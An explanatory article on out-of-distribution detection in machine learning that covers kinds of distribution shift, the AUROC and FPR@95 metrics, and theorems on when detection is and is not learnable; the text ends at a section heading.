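# Whether machine learning systems can recognize out-of-distribution inputs

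## What out-of-distribution detection is and how it is scored

Out-of-distribution detection is the machine learning task of recognizing when an input comes from a different source than the data developers used to train and test a model. Developers measure a model's error rate on examples of the same kind as its training data, but after release the model also receives other kinds of input. The measured error rate holds for inputs like those in the test and is a guess for any others. The practical question is therefore whether the system, or the people responsible for it, can tell when it has left the situations its testing covered.

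*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016), a research agenda on accidents in machine learning systems, illustrates the problem with a cleaning robot trained on factory floors. In an office, the robot may use cleaning materials that are far too harsh, or wash a pet with soap because it never encountered pets in training. Speech recognizers trained on clean recordings do badly on noisy ones, yet they often assign high confidence to their wrong transcriptions, which some of the paper's authors had seen in their own systems. The output then gives no sign of the failure, and a safety check that relies on such a model can also fail without warning.

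Newer systems can leave the conditions they were tested in in more ways than a robot that moves to a different building. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) lists changes that deployment can introduce, such as new users, tasks, tools, feedback and interactions. It also cautions that a change of distribution does not prove that a system has failed, since that depends largely on which features changed and how robust the system is to the change.

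### Kinds of shift

Suppose a classifier that labels photographs as "cat" or "dog" is trained on ordinary, sharp pictures of cats and dogs. Inputs from the same distribution as its training data are in-distribution (ID). Inputs from any other distribution are out-of-distribution (OOD), such as pictures of an airplane, a fox, or a blurred cat. The airplane example comes from *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (Li, Lu and colleagues, 2025), and the fox example comes from *Handling Out-of-Distribution Data* (Tamang, Bouadjenek and colleagues, 2025).

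The airplane and the fox are cases of semantic shift. They belong to classes the model wasn't trained on, so both of its possible answers are wrong. The blurred cat is a case of covariate shift because the picture looks different, but the label "cat" is still correct and available to the model. If $x$ is the input and $y$ is the label, covariate shift changes $P(x)$ but not $P(y \mid x)$, while semantic shift introduces values of $y$ that never occurred in training. *Dissecting Out-of-Distribution Detection and Open-Set Recognition* (2024) treats these as two independent axes. A driving system faces semantic shift when it encounters its first bicycle, and covariate shift when night falls on a street full of familiar objects.

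Researchers also sort OOD inputs by how closely they resemble the ID data. The fox is near OOD and the airplane is far OOD, but the distinction is loosely defined. *Recent Advances in Out-of-Distribution Detection with CLIP-Like Models* (2025) bases it on similarity of meaning to the ID dataset, whereas *COOkeD* (2025), a paper on combining several detectors, counts a dataset as near if only its classes are new and as far if its images also look markedly different. A photograph of an airplane is far from cats and dogs in meaning, but it may have been taken with the same camera, so it could count as near under the second definition.

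This scheme does not cover another kind of change, in which the inputs stay the same but the correct answers change. Tamang and colleagues mention models that predict electricity demand from the hour, temperature and humidity, and that fail once people adopt renewable energy. A hot afternoon produces the same three readings before and after the change, so a detector that examines only the input cannot detect that the correct prediction is now different.

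### A score and a threshold

Detectors use very different methods, but each one computes a single score $s(x)$ for an input, with a higher score meaning the input is more likely ID. The developer chooses a threshold $\tau$, and the detector accepts the input if $s(x) \geq \tau$ and flags it otherwise. How to handle a flagged input is a separate decision. The model may abstain, or a fallback system or a person may take over.

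Such a rule can err by flagging an ordinary cat or by accepting an airplane, and moving the threshold reduces one error but increases the other. *Evaluating Epistemic Uncertainty* (2026) restates a classical result that no score handles this trade-off better than the ratio of two probability densities, $p_{\mathrm{ID}}(x)/p_{\mathrm{OOD}}(x)$. To compute this ratio, a developer would need to know how the unfamiliar inputs are distributed, and the best score changes with that distribution.

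The usual measure of a detector's quality is the AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. The curve plots the share of ID inputs that the detector accepts against the share of OOD inputs it accepts, as the threshold varies across its full range. The area equals the probability that a random ID input scores higher than a random OOD input, with ties counting as one half.

$$\mathrm{AUROC} = P\big(s(x_{\mathrm{ID}}) > s(x_{\mathrm{OOD}})\big) + \tfrac{1}{2}\,P\big(s(x_{\mathrm{ID}}) = s(x_{\mathrm{OOD}})\big)$$

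Guessing gives an AUROC of 50% and perfect separation gives 100%. Suppose four ID pictures of cats and dogs score 0.99, 0.95, 0.90 and 0.60, the fox scores 0.92 and the airplane scores 0.50. Pairing each ID picture with each OOD picture makes eight pairs. The ID picture scores higher in all four pairs with the airplane and in two of the four with the fox, so the AUROC is 6/8, or 75%.

The other common figure, FPR@95, is the share of OOD inputs that the detector accepts when its threshold is set to accept 95% of ID inputs. Lower is better. Four ID pictures are too few for an exact 95%, but a threshold of 0.60 accepts all four, rejects the airplane and accepts the fox, so it accepts half of the OOD inputs. FPR stands for "false positive rate". By convention the *positive* class is ID, not OOD as the name might suggest, so a false positive is an OOD input that the detector mistook for ID.

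The convention is common but not universal. The benchmark suite *OpenOOD* (2022) counts ID as positive, while *OpenMIBOOD* (2025), a suite for medical images, counts OOD as positive. Swapping the roles leaves the AUROC unchanged but makes FPR@95 a different quantity. According to *Out-of-Distribution Detection on Graphs* (2025), some studies set the threshold to catch 95% of the OOD inputs and report the share of ID inputs wrongly flagged.

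A detector can have a high AUROC and still accept many OOD inputs at the FPR@95 threshold. In *Enhancing The Reliability of Out-of-distribution Image Detection in Neural Networks*, Liang, Li and Srikant (2017) compared their method, ODIN, with an earlier baseline on a network trained on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes. The OOD inputs were cropped images from another dataset, Tiny ImageNet. The baseline had an AUROC of 95.3% but an FPR@95 of 34.7%, meaning it accepted over a third of the OOD images. ODIN had an AUROC of 99.1% and an FPR@95 of 4.3%. On a harder pairing, which used a network trained on the hundred classes of CIFAR-100 and resized images instead of cropped ones, ODIN still had an AUROC of 90.7% but accepted 44.3% of the OOD inputs.

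Humblot-Renaux, Escalera and Moeslund (2023), in *Beyond AUROC & co. for evaluating out-of-distribution detection performance*, object that standard metrics such as the AUROC take little account of the choice of threshold, and propose a metric that penalizes poor separation between ID and OOD scores. If every ID input scored 0.51 and every OOD input 0.50, for example, the AUROC would be 100%, but the threshold would have to fall within a gap of 0.01. In practice, the developer must choose it before seeing the OOD inputs it is supposed to stop.

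### When unfamiliar inputs are rare

Benchmarks usually contain a generous supply of OOD inputs. A deployed system may meet few, and this changes what an alarm is worth. Suppose that 1 input in 1,000 is OOD, that the threshold accepts 95% of ID inputs, and that the detector catches 90% of OOD inputs (an FPR@95 of 10%, better than many of the published figures). Out of a million inputs:

| | Total | Flagged | Accepted |
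|---|---|---|---|
| OOD | 1,000 | 900 | 100 |
| ID | 999,000 | 49,950 | 949,050 |

The detector raises 50,850 alarms, of which 900, or about 1.8%, are real. Whoever reviews the alarms will dismiss about 55 cats and dogs for every fox. On a test set with equal numbers of ID and OOD inputs, about 95% of the same detector's alarms would be real at the same threshold.

The AUROC reflects none of this because, as *OOD-RL-Bench* (2026) notes, it does not change with how common each kind of input is. In *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks*, Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016) warned that the AUROC is not ideal when one class is much rarer than the other, and they also reported a measure based on precision, the share of alarms that are real. This measure helps only partly, because precision on a benchmark depends on the benchmark's mixture of inputs,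 and the mixture in deployment is normally unknown.

How much it matters that only 1.8% of alarms are real depends on what happens to a flagged picture. If it goes to a slower and more careful program, flagging 5% of the traffic may be acceptable. If it goes to a person, that person will probably stop looking. For half of the alarms to be real at the same catch rate, the developer would have to cut false alarms from 5% of ID inputs to about 0.09%, a much stricter requirement than the one FPR@95 measures.

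### Detecting a shift and generalizing across it

The scoring described so far leaves out the blurred cat, which is hard to place because the classifier could still label it correctly. A system can cope with an unfamiliar input by getting it right anyway, which is generalization, or by noticing that it is unfamiliar and holding back, which is detection. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* says that a model should often perform well on the new distribution and that there should be some signal when it does not. A system that generalized perfectly would not need a detector, but this classifier cannot generalize to the fox because it has no label for it.

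Most of the field therefore handles the two kinds of shift separately. *Generalized Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Yang, Zhou and colleagues, 2021) describes detecting semantic shift as the mainstream task and leaves covariate shift largely to research on generalization. *COOkeD* also treats covariate-shifted inputs as ID, on the grounds that the classifier should be able to handle them. So although the blurred cat is OOD by the literal definition, it usually counts as ID in scoring, and flagging it counts as a mistake.

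Real detectors make this mistake often. *ImageNet-OOD* (2023) applied a modest covariate shift to an image that three modern detectors had all scored higher than 99% of a set of images from unknown classes. The shift changed neither the correct label nor the model's prediction, but the image now scored higher than only 83.7% of the unknown-class images on one detector, and 61.6% and 61.4% on the others. *Full-Spectrum Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2022) found that methods meant to detect new classes rely heavily on covariate shift, which a simple statistical model of low-level image features detects almost perfectly. A good benchmark score may therefore partly reflect differences in style or image quality between two datasets, rather than the novelty of what the images show.

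Still, the conventional division does not suit every use. Yang and colleagues define the detector's job more broadly, as finding inputs to which the model "cannot or does not want to generalize". There may be good reason for a medical classifier to reject any scan that differs from its training data, even if it has learned the disease. The same goes for a driving system at night, when the objects are familiar but performance may well drop. Whether to flag a blurred cat depends on how often the classifier identifies blurred cats correctly and how much harm an error would do, especially if it could not be undone.

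### Where the field came from

Methods for recognizing one class without examples of anything outside it are older than deep learning. Engineers who monitor helicopter gearboxes or nuclear plants have plenty of data from normal operation and little or none from catastrophic failure. One-class classification, a term from the 1990s, covers methods that learn what normal data look like and flag whatever doesn't fit.

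A second root is the reject option, which lets a classifier decline to answer. *Classification with Reject Option* (2025) traces it to C. K. Chow in 1957. Chow's rule rejects an input when the largest class probability falls below $1 - \lambda$, where $\lambda$ is the penalty for a rejection relative to that for an error. If the penalty for a rejection is a tenth of that for an error, the classifier should answer only when it is at least 90% sure. The rule is optimal if the probabilities are correct, but they cover only the known classes. It therefore rejects a half-hidden animal that could equally be a cat or a dog, but accepts a fox that the classifier labels "dog" with 99% probability. *Machine Learning with a Reject Option* (Hendrickx, Perini and colleagues, 2021) accordingly distinguishes ambiguity rejection from novelty rejection.

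In 2016, *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* called for ways to detect when a model is in a situation that its training data did not cover. Hendrycks and Gimpel published the first deep-learning baseline the same year, using the classifier's highest class probability as the score. Their paper set standard tasks and metrics and, according to *A Unified Survey on Anomaly, Novelty, Open-Set, and Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2021), coined the term "out-of-distribution detection". Its results were uneven. The AUROC was 95% with CIFAR-10 as ID data and photographs of scenes as OOD data, but 61%, not far above guessing, for a part-of-speech tagger trained on the *Wall Street Journal* with weblog text as OOD data.

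### What learning theory promises

Ordinary supervised learning has a guarantee that OOD detection lacks. In probably approximately correct (PAC) learning, an algorithm uses $n$ examples to pick a rule from a fixed family. With probability at least $1 - \delta$, the rule's error on new inputs is at most $\varepsilon$ above that of the best rule in the family, and with enough examples both $\delta$ and $\varepsilon$ can be as small as one likes. For a suitable family, this holds for any distribution, provided that the new inputs come from the same distribution as the examples. In OOD detection, some of them do not. Fang, Li and colleagues (2024), in *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection*, describe the test data as a mixture, $(1-\pi)\,D_{\mathrm{ID}} + \pi\,D_{\mathrm{OOD}}$, where $\pi$ is the share of OOD inputs. The algorithm must separate the two components, but its examples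 all come from $D_{\mathrm{ID}}$ and carry no information about $D_{\mathrm{OOD}}$ or $\pi$. More pictures of cats and dogs, for example, will improve its estimate of what cats and dogs look like, but they cannot show which other things will turn up. Fang and colleagues prove that if the range of possible OOD distributions is wide enough, no algorithm can achieve the PAC guarantee for detection.

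## Why no detector can succeed against every unseen distribution

A proof that something cannot be learned must define exactly what learning it would mean. Fang, Li and colleagues (2022), in *Is Out-of-Distribution Detection Learnable?*, gave such a definition for detectors that accept or reject each input, and their 2024 journal article extended it to scores that only rank inputs. From $n$ labeled ID examples alone, the algorithm must produce a detector, $h$, that gives each new input either one of the known classes or a single extra label for everything unfamiliar. The fox and the airplane share the extra label because the detector has to reject them but not tell them apart.

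### What it would mean to learn detection

A detector can go wrong on ID inputs, by rejecting a cat or calling it a dog, and on OOD inputs, by accepting a fox. Let $R_{\mathrm{in}}(h)$ be its average loss on ID inputs and $R_{\mathrm{out}}(h)$ its average loss on OOD inputs. If every mistake costs 1, these are simply two error rates. When a share $\pi$ of the inputs is OOD, the overall risk is

$$R_\pi(h) = (1-\pi)\,R_{\mathrm{in}}(h) + \pi\,R_{\mathrm{out}}(h).$$

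A detector might err on 4% of pictures of cats and dogs and wrongly accept 30% of unfamiliar pictures. Its overall error rate would then be about 4.3% if 1 picture in 100 is unfamiliar, and 17% if half are. The developer cannot tell from the training data which figure applies.

Fang and colleagues call detection learnable under risk if there is an algorithm $A$ and a sequence $\varepsilon(n)$ shrinking to zero such that

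$$\mathbb{E}_S\Big[R_\pi(A(S)) - \inf_{h \in \mathcal{H}} R_\pi(h)\Big] \leq \varepsilon(n)$$

for every domain in the domain space and every $\pi$. Here $S$ is a training sample of $n$ ID examples, $A(S)$ is the detector that the algorithm builds from it, and $\mathbb{E}_S$ averages over the samples it might have received. $\mathcal{H}$ is the family of detectors available, for instance all those that a given neural network can represent, and the infimum is the lowest risk that the family can reach or approach. A weaker definition, in which each domain comes with one fixed share, turns out to be equivalent as long as the domain space allows every share (Theorem 1 of the journal article).

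The definition requires an algorithm only to come close to the best detector in the family, even if that detector accepts a third of all foxes. However, the same $\varepsilon(n)$ must hold for every domain. With such an algorithm, a developer who wanted to be within one percentage point of the best detector could find out how many examples are enough without knowing anything about the unfamiliar inputs to come. PAC learning offers this kind of assurance for ordinary classification.

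### Why the lowest risk has to be a straight line

For any fixed detector, the risk plotted against $\pi$ is a straight line from $R_{\mathrm{in}}(h)$ at $\pi = 0$ to $R_{\mathrm{out}}(h)$ at $\pi = 1$. The algorithm's expected risk, which averages over training samples, is also a straight line at every sample size, because the samples contain no OOD inputs and do not depend on $\pi$.

The lowest risk in the family can bend. At each value of $\pi$ it is the risk of whichever detector happens to be best there, and a different detector may be best at another value. An algorithm that learns detection must approach this lowest risk at every $\pi$. Since straight lines can only converge to a straight line, detection is learnable only if

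$$\inf_{h} R_\pi(h) = (1-\pi)\inf_{h} R_{\mathrm{in}}(h) + \pi \inf_{h} R_{\mathrm{out}}(h) \quad \text{for every } \pi.$$

This is Condition 1, the linear condition. Fang and colleagues arrived at it through an experiment in which they trained an existing detector on 15,000, 20,000 and 25,000 examples and plotted its risk against the share of OOD data. When the ID and OOD data overlapped, the lowest achievable risk formed a bent line, but the detector's risk formed a straight line at all three sample sizes. When there was a gap between the ID and OOD data, both lines were straight.

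The condition holds for a domain exactly when a single detector can get arbitrarily close to the lowest possible ID risk and the lowest possible OOD risk at the same time. In that case there is no trade-off between false alarms and misses, so the developer does not need to know $\pi$. If there is a trade-off, the right compromise depends on $\pi$, and the developer cannot determine that compromise from the training data.

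Theorem 2 applies the condition to a domain space with only one pair of distributions, where the only unknown is $\pi$, the share of unfamiliar inputs. Here the condition is sufficient as well as necessary. An algorithm can then ignore its training data and return a detector that is nearly optimal on both familiar and unfamiliar inputs. But if the condition fails, detection is unlearnable even for a developer who knows the distribution of unfamiliar inputs exactly.

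### An example with overlapping distributions

Suppose each input is a single number, there is one known class, and every mistake has a loss of 1. The ID inputs are uniform on $[0,2]$ and the OOD inputs are uniform on $[1,3]$. A detector should accept everything below 1 and reject everything above 2. The difficulty is the overlap between 1 and 2, which contains half of the ID inputs and half of the OOD inputs.

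Accepting the overlap lets through half of the OOD inputs, which gives a risk of $\pi/2$. Rejecting it raises a false alarm for half of the ID inputs, which gives a risk of $(1-\pi)/2$. Accepting only part of the overlap gives a risk between these two, so the lowest possible risk is $\min(\pi, 1-\pi)/2$.

| OOD share $\pi$ | Accept the overlap | Reject the overlap | Accept half of it | Lowest possible risk | Value required by Condition 1 |
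|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.05 | 0.45 | 0.25 | 0.05 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0 |
| 0.9 | 0.45 | 0.05 | 0.25 | 0.05 | 0 |

The required value is 0 because a detector that accepts every input makes no ID errors, and one that rejects every input makes no OOD errors. No single detector avoids both kinds of error, so the condition fails.

More data does not help, because even a sample large enough to establish that the ID inputs are uniform on $[0,2]$ leaves the algorithm to decide whether to accept inputs in the overlap without knowing $\pi$. Accepting them all puts its risk almost 0.5 above the lowest possible when nearly all inputs are OOD, and rejecting them all does the same when nearly all inputs are ID. Accepting half of them limits the worst excess to about 0.25, and no algorithm can do better.

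Knowing the share $\pi$ would remove the obstacle. Garov and Chaudhuri (2025), in *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection*, define learnability with the share known to the algorithm and note that detection can then be learnable despite overlap. If $\pi$ is known to be 0.5, all treatments of the overlap are equally good, so the problem is formally learnable, but the resulting detector still misclassifies a quarter of its inputs. "Learnable" means that an algorithm can match the best available detector, which may itself be too poor to rely on.

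### Every possible pair of distributions

The largest domain space contains every possible pair of ID and OOD distributions. Fang and colleagues prove that detection is not learnable under risk in this space if the family of detectors the algorithm chooses from includes two that disagree about whether to accept some input (Theorem 4). If all the detectors agree on every input, the choice makes no difference and there is nothing to learn.

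The proof needs only one input, a picture that detector $h_1$ accepts and detector $h_2$ rejects. Suppose every ID and OOD input in the domain is that picture. Then $h_2$ makes no OOD errors, and $h_1$ makes no ID errors provided it labels the picture correctly, so Condition 1 requires a lowest risk of zero. But accepting the picture is wrong with probability $\pi$ and rejecting it is wrong with probability $1-\pi$, so the lowest risk is $\min(\pi, 1-\pi)$, which reaches 0.5 when $\pi = 0.5$.

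A partial overlap between the ID and OOD distributions, like the one between 1 and 2, is enough for the result. The one-picture domain, where the two distributions are identical, is only the shortest way to reach it. Lemma 1 covers any domain whose ID and OOD distributions overlap, provided that the family of detectors can classify ID inputs perfectly when there are no OOD inputs, and OOD inputs perfectly when there are no ID inputs. Every decision within the overlap then adds error that Condition 1 does not allow for. When there is one known class and the detectors are fully connected neural networks, a single overlapping domain in the domain space makes detection unlearnable (Theorem 18). The same theorem covers detectors that put a threshold on such a network's highest class probability. With several known classes, Fang and colleagues conjecture that there are exceptions, since overlap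 among those classes already rules out perfect classification of ID inputs.

It is harder to say how often real ID and OOD data overlap. Two photographs of different animals are almost never identical pixel for pixel, but a small or blurred picture could show either a fox or a dog. Fang and colleagues suggest that some near-OOD tasks involve overlap and so may not be learnable. Their examples of near-OOD tasks include detecting CIFAR-100 images as OOD when CIFAR-10 is the ID data. They leave open when near-OOD detection is feasible.

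### Distributions that never overlap

If overlap were the whole problem, one could hope for a guarantee limited to domains in which no input can come from both distributions. Theorem 5 rules this out for a broad class of detectors. It has three assumptions:

- For every input, the family contains at least one detector that rejects it.
- There is no limit to how many distinct inputs a detector in the family can accept.
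- The family has a finite Vapnik-Chervonenkis (VC) dimension.

The VC dimension measures how flexible a family of detectors is. It is the largest number of inputs on which the family can produce every possible pattern of acceptances and rejections. For example, detectors that accept an interval of the number line and reject everything outside it can produce all four patterns on two points. On any three points, however, they cannot accept the outer two and reject the middle one, so their VC dimension is 2.

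The missing pattern is enough to make these detectors fail. Suppose a sensor reads 1 or 3, equally often, in normal operation, and reads 2 when something unfamiliar happens. The two distributions have no reading in common. Accepting the interval from 1 to 3 produces no ID errors, and accepting only a short interval around 1 produces no OOD errors, so Condition 1 again requires a lowest risk of zero. The actual lowest risk is the smaller of $\pi$, for accepting all three readings, and $(1-\pi)/2$, for accepting only the reading 1. When a third of the readings are unfamiliar, both options have a risk of one third. A training sample of 1s and 3s gives no reason to prefer either option.

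The general proof, in the appendix of the journal article, shows in three steps that such a pattern exists for any family that meets the assumptions.

1. Choose a set of inputs that is larger than the VC dimension by at least two and that some detector in the family accepts in full. A standard counting result, the Sauer-Shelah lemma, limits how many patterns the family can produce on this set. On four points, for instance, there are 16 possible patterns and intervals produce only 11. The lemma guarantees that the family misses at least one pattern that mixes acceptances with rejections.
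2. Build a domain from the missing pattern. The inputs that the pattern accepts become the ID distribution and the inputs that it rejects become the OOD distribution, with the ID labels chosen to match those of the detector that accepts the whole set. The supports are disjoint and the lowest ID risk is zero, but no detector in the family gets everything right. If detection were learnable, Condition 1 would then force the lowest OOD risk to be above zero, which means that no detector could reject all of the OOD inputs.
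3. Now treat each OOD input as a separate OOD distribution. By the first assumption, some detector rejects it. The domain space also contains these single-input domains and their mixtures, all with the same ID distribution, so the algorithm cannot tell from its training data which of them it faces. To learn detection it would need one detector that rejects all of the OOD inputs, and step 2 has just excluded this. The contradiction shows that detection is not learnable.

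A finite VC dimension is enough for ordinary supervised learning. With enough labeled examples, every rule in the family has nearly the same error rate on the sample as on new inputs, so the algorithm can pick the rule that does best on the sample. This would work for the sensor if its training data included labeled 2s in realistic proportions. The algorithm would accept all three readings when 2s were rare, and only one of them when 2s were common. Without any 2s, the sample provides an estimate of $R_{\mathrm{in}}$ for every detector but no estimate of $R_{\mathrm{out}}$. A low VC dimension makes the estimate of $R_{\mathrm{in}}$ more accurate, but it cannot replace the missing estimate of $R_{\mathrm{out}}$.

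A more flexible family of detectors still fails, but on more complicated cases. Detectors that accept two separate intervals can handle the readings 1, 2 and 3, but they fail on five points where ID and OOD alternate. Garov and Chaudhuri prove that detection remains unlearnable for disjoint supports in general, even if a detector may accept any set of inputs.

The assumptions fit neural networks fairly well. Fang and colleagues note that feed-forward networks with suitable activation functions generally have a finite VC dimension, and show that fully connected networks meet the first assumption. The second assumption, strictly speaking, fails for digital pictures because there are only finitely many of them. This matters little in practice because the proof requires only a detector that accepts slightly more inputs than the family's VC dimension. There are about $10^{7398}$ possible color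 pictures of 32 by 32 pixels with 256 levels for each of three colors, far more than the VC dimension of any network that could be built.

### Ranking inputs without a threshold

The difficulty so far could come from having to commit to a decision, which the AUROC does not require. In the overlap example, the score $-x$, which ranks smaller numbers as more familiar, achieves the highest possible AUROC, 87.5%, for every value of $\pi$. The example therefore presents an obstacle to learning under risk but not under the AUROC.

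Fang and colleagues therefore give a second definition. Detection is learnable under the AUROC if some algorithm comes within $\varepsilon(n)$ of the highest AUROC in its family of scores, for every domain, with $\varepsilon(n)$ again shrinking to zero. What remains unknown is which OOD distribution will turn up. Take two candidates, $Q$ and $Q'$, with the same ID distribution, and write $A(s; Q)$ for the AUROC of a score $s$ when the OOD inputs come from $Q$. Condition 2 requires that, for every weight $\lambda$ between 0 and 1,

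$$\sup_s A\big(s;\, \lambda Q + (1-\lambda) Q'\big) = \lambda \sup_s A(s; Q) + (1-\lambda) \sup_s A(s; Q').$$

The reasoning resembles that behind Condition 1. A fixed score's AUROC on a mixture of OOD distributions is the weighted average of its AUROCs on the individual distributions. An algorithm that learns detection has the same training data whether the OOD distribution is $Q$ or $Q'$, so the same score must approach the best AUROC on each. On a mixture of $Q$ and $Q'$, that score's AUROC therefore approaches the weighted average of the two best values.

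The overlap example violates Condition 2 if we add a second possible OOD distribution. Let the ID inputs be uniform on $[0,2]$ as before, and let the OOD inputs be uniform either on $[1,3]$ or on $[-1,1]$. The score $-x$ has an AUROC of 87.5% against $[1,3]$ but only 12.5% against $[-1,1]$, far worse than guessing. The score $x$ has the same two results in reverse. A score that favors inputs near 1, the middle of the ID range, has an AUROC of 75% against both. No score can exceed 75% on an equal mixture of the two OOD distributions, but the condition requires 87.5%. Every algorithm therefore falls at least 12.5 percentage points short of the best AUROC on at least one of the two.

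The same can happen with a detector trained only on photographs of cats and dogs. If the unfamiliar animals are foxes, the detector should be more likely to flag pictures that look like dogs, but if they are lynxes, it should be more likely to flag pictures that look like cats. The training photographs don't contain the information needed to choose between these policies.

Theorem 6 reduces the problem to two inputs, $x$ and $x'$, each making up half of the ID distribution. If all OOD inputs are $x$, the best score ranks $x'$ above $x$ and has an AUROC of 75%. The best ranking reverses if all OOD inputs are $x'$. If the OOD inputs are an equal mixture of the two, their distribution is identical to the ID distribution, so every score has an AUROC of 50%. This construction works for any family containing two scores that order some pair of inputs in opposite ways, so detection with such a family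 is not learnable under the AUROC across all domains.

Theorem 7, which covers disjoint supports, assumes that for every input the family contains a score that ranks it below all others, and that the family's comparisons between pairs of inputs have a finite VC dimension $d$. Detection is then unlearnable under the AUROC if there are at least $(28d+14)\log(14d+7)$ possible inputs. With natural logarithms, this is about 128 inputs for $d = 1$ and about 650 billion for $d = 10^9$, which is still a negligible fraction of all possible small color images.

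The proof is by counting. A set of $m$ inputs can be split into non-empty ID and OOD parts in $2^m - 2$ ways. The number of splits that the family can rank perfectly grows only as a power of $m$, so for large enough $m$ there is a split it cannot rank perfectly. Yet the family could perfectly rank each OOD input in that split on its own, and Condition 2 would then require it to rank them all perfectly together.

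These results show that the impossibility does not come only from an unknown share or a badly chosen threshold, but they are less complete than the results for risk. Fang and colleagues describe Condition 2 as the weaker of the two necessary conditions, so detection may still be unlearnable in a domain space that satisfies it.

### What a worst-case theorem rules out

All of these theorems concern a whole domain space. For any algorithm, the space contains domains on which it performs worse than the best available detector by at least a certain margin, however many ID examples it receives. The theorems do not show that such domains are common, or that a particular detector will fail on a particular shift.

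A detector that accepts exactly the numbers from 0 to 2 makes no errors if the OOD inputs are uniform on $[5,6]$, accepts half of them if they are uniform on $[1,3]$, and accepts all of them if they are uniform on $[0.5,1.5]$. The theorems do not rule out a deployment where only the first case occurs. They assign no probabilities to domains, so they cannot be used to calculate an expected failure rate.

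High benchmark scores are therefore no evidence against the theorems. ODIN's AUROC of 99.1%, for example, is a result for one pair of datasets, while a guarantee would have to cover every pair in the domain space. Garov and Chaudhuri think it plausible that practical methods succeed because real data and benchmarks have favorable properties, but they leave this to future work. *Beyond Binary Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) describes detection as not generally PAC-learnable "in distribution-free settings", that is, without restrictions on the distributions. Without that qualification the claim would be false, because the theorems rule out only universal detectors.

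The theorems imply that no developer can truthfully promise that a detector trained only on ID data will come close to the best achievable performance whatever unfamiliar inputs arrive. Collecting more ID data or switching to another algorithm that uses the same data does not change this. Fang and colleagues conclude that we should not expect any algorithm to work universally and that different scenarios need different algorithms.

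How much this matters depends on where the unfamiliar inputs come from. The domains in the proofs are artificial, and naturally occurring inputs have no particular tendency to follow the pattern that a given family of detectors misses. But if an attacker can try many inputs and keep those that the detector accepts, it is reasonable to expect the worst case.

The theorems also depend on the algorithm having only ID samples and on the domain space being too broad. Fang and colleagues leave out methods that train on sample outliers because they consider access to such data a strong assumption. Unlabeled inputs from deployment would also supply some of the missing information, since some of them are OOD. A developer with neither kind of data has to narrow the domain space by making an assumption about the OOD inputs that will arrive, for example that they all lie at least a certain distance from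 the ID data. Fang and colleagues, like Garov and Chaudhuri, prove that detection is learnable under several assumptions of this kind, but the guarantee applies only if the assumption is true, which ID data alone cannot confirm.

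## Assumptions under which detection can be learned

Some of the assumptions that make detection learnable restrict the ID data, which a developer can sample, and others restrict inputs that nobody has seen yet.

### Few possible inputs, or few possible ID distributions

A detector that accepts a single interval fails on the sensor whose normal readings are 1 and 3, but one that may accept any set of readings can accept those that occurred in training and reject the rest. Fang and colleagues consider the case with one known class, finitely many possible inputs, and ID and OOD supports that do not overlap. They assume that the family of available detectors includes one that accepts everything and, for each input, one that rejects it. Under these conditions, they prove that detection is learnable if and only if the family contains every possible detector, except perhaps the one that rejects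 everything (Theorem 8). Theorem 9 extends the "if" direction to several known classes by pairing such a detector with an ordinary classifier, provided that the loss for calling a cat a dog is no greater than the loss for flagging the cat as OOD.

Such an algorithm can memorize the training examples and flag every other input. An input with probability $p$ is missing from $n$ training examples with probability $(1-p)^n$, so it adds $p(1-p)^n$ to the expected rate of false alarms. That product is at most $1/(en)$, where $e \approx 2.718$, so with $N$ possible inputs the expected rate is at most $N/(en)$. A control panel with ten switches has 1,024 states, and 7,535 examples bring the bound below 5%. The theorem also covers small color pictures, but there are far too many possible pictures for the bound to be useful.

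Theorem 11 allows infinitely many inputs within a bounded region but only finitely many ID distributions. Suppose a hospital knows that its scans come from one of five scanner models, and knows the distribution each model produces. The algorithm then only has to identify the model from the training data and return a detector prepared in advance. Detection is learnable in this setting if and only if a compatibility condition holds: for each ID distribution, a single detector must come as close as desired to the lowest ID risk and, at the same time, to the lowest OOD risk for every OOD distribution that could accompany it. Fang and colleagues motivate the setting by noting that researchers only ever have finitely many ID datasets, but a dataset is only a sample from a distribution, and an algorithm of this kind needs to know the possible distributions beforehand.

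In the density-based spaces of Theorem 12, an equal mixture of ID and OOD inputs must have a density between $1/b$ and $b$ throughout a fixed region of finite volume. OOD inputs therefore occupy every part of the region that ID inputs leave empty, and neither kind is too concentrated in one place. Parts of the region without training data then belong to OOD inputs, and a detector that accepts a small part by mistake lets through few of them. Detection is learnable if the family also contains an error-free detector for each domain and has a finite Natarajan dimension, which is the counterpart of the VC dimension for several classes. The excess risk shrinks almost as fast as $1/\sqrt{n}$. A photo service that receives photos of foxes but never of airplanes would violate the lower bound on the density if the region included airplanes.

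### Accepting only what cannot be OOD

Garov and Chaudhuri build their results around one cautious rule, the Maximal Zero OOD Risk Procedure. Given a training sample $S$ and a domain space $\mathcal{D}$, it accepts the set

$$\mathcal{B}(S) = \bigcap_{D \in \mathcal{D},\; S \subseteq \mathrm{supp}(D_{\mathrm{ID}})} \mathrm{supp}(D_{\mathrm{OOD}})^c .$$

The rule accepts an input only if none of the domains that could have produced the training sample could produce that input as OOD. The true domain is always one of these, so the rule never accepts an OOD input. All its errors are false alarms, and the remaining question is whether these disappear as the training set grows.

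Whether detection can be learned depends partly on the definition of learning. Fang and colleagues use uniform learnability, in which one number of examples, known in advance, is enough for every domain. Under non-uniform learnability, the algorithm keeps drawing examples until it can meet the permitted error $\varepsilon$ and chance of failure $\delta$. It stops with probability 1, but no single number of examples is enough for every domain, so the developer can't know in advance how many it will need.

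Garov and Chaudhuri leave out the labels of the known classes. They show that, when the supports are disjoint, a learnable detector and a learnable classifier combine into a system that does both. They also show that, if every domain has an error-free detector, an algorithm that can learn detection when given the share $\pi$ of OOD inputs can be turned into one that does not need $\pi$.

### Why disjoint supports are not enough

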